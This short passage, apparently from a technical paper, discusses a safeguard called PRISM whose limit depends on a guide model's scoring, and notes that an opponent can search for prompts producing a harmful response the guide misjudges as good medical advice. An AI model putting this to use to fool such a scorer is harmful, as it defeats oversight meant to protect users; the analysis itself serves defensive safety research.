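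The limit in PRISM still depends on how the guide scores each response. If the guide scores a harmful response as a good medical answer, the limit on that response is loose for every prompt, and an opponent can look for prompts that produce it. An opponent needs to find only one such error, while tests on sampled responses show how often these errors occur on average.
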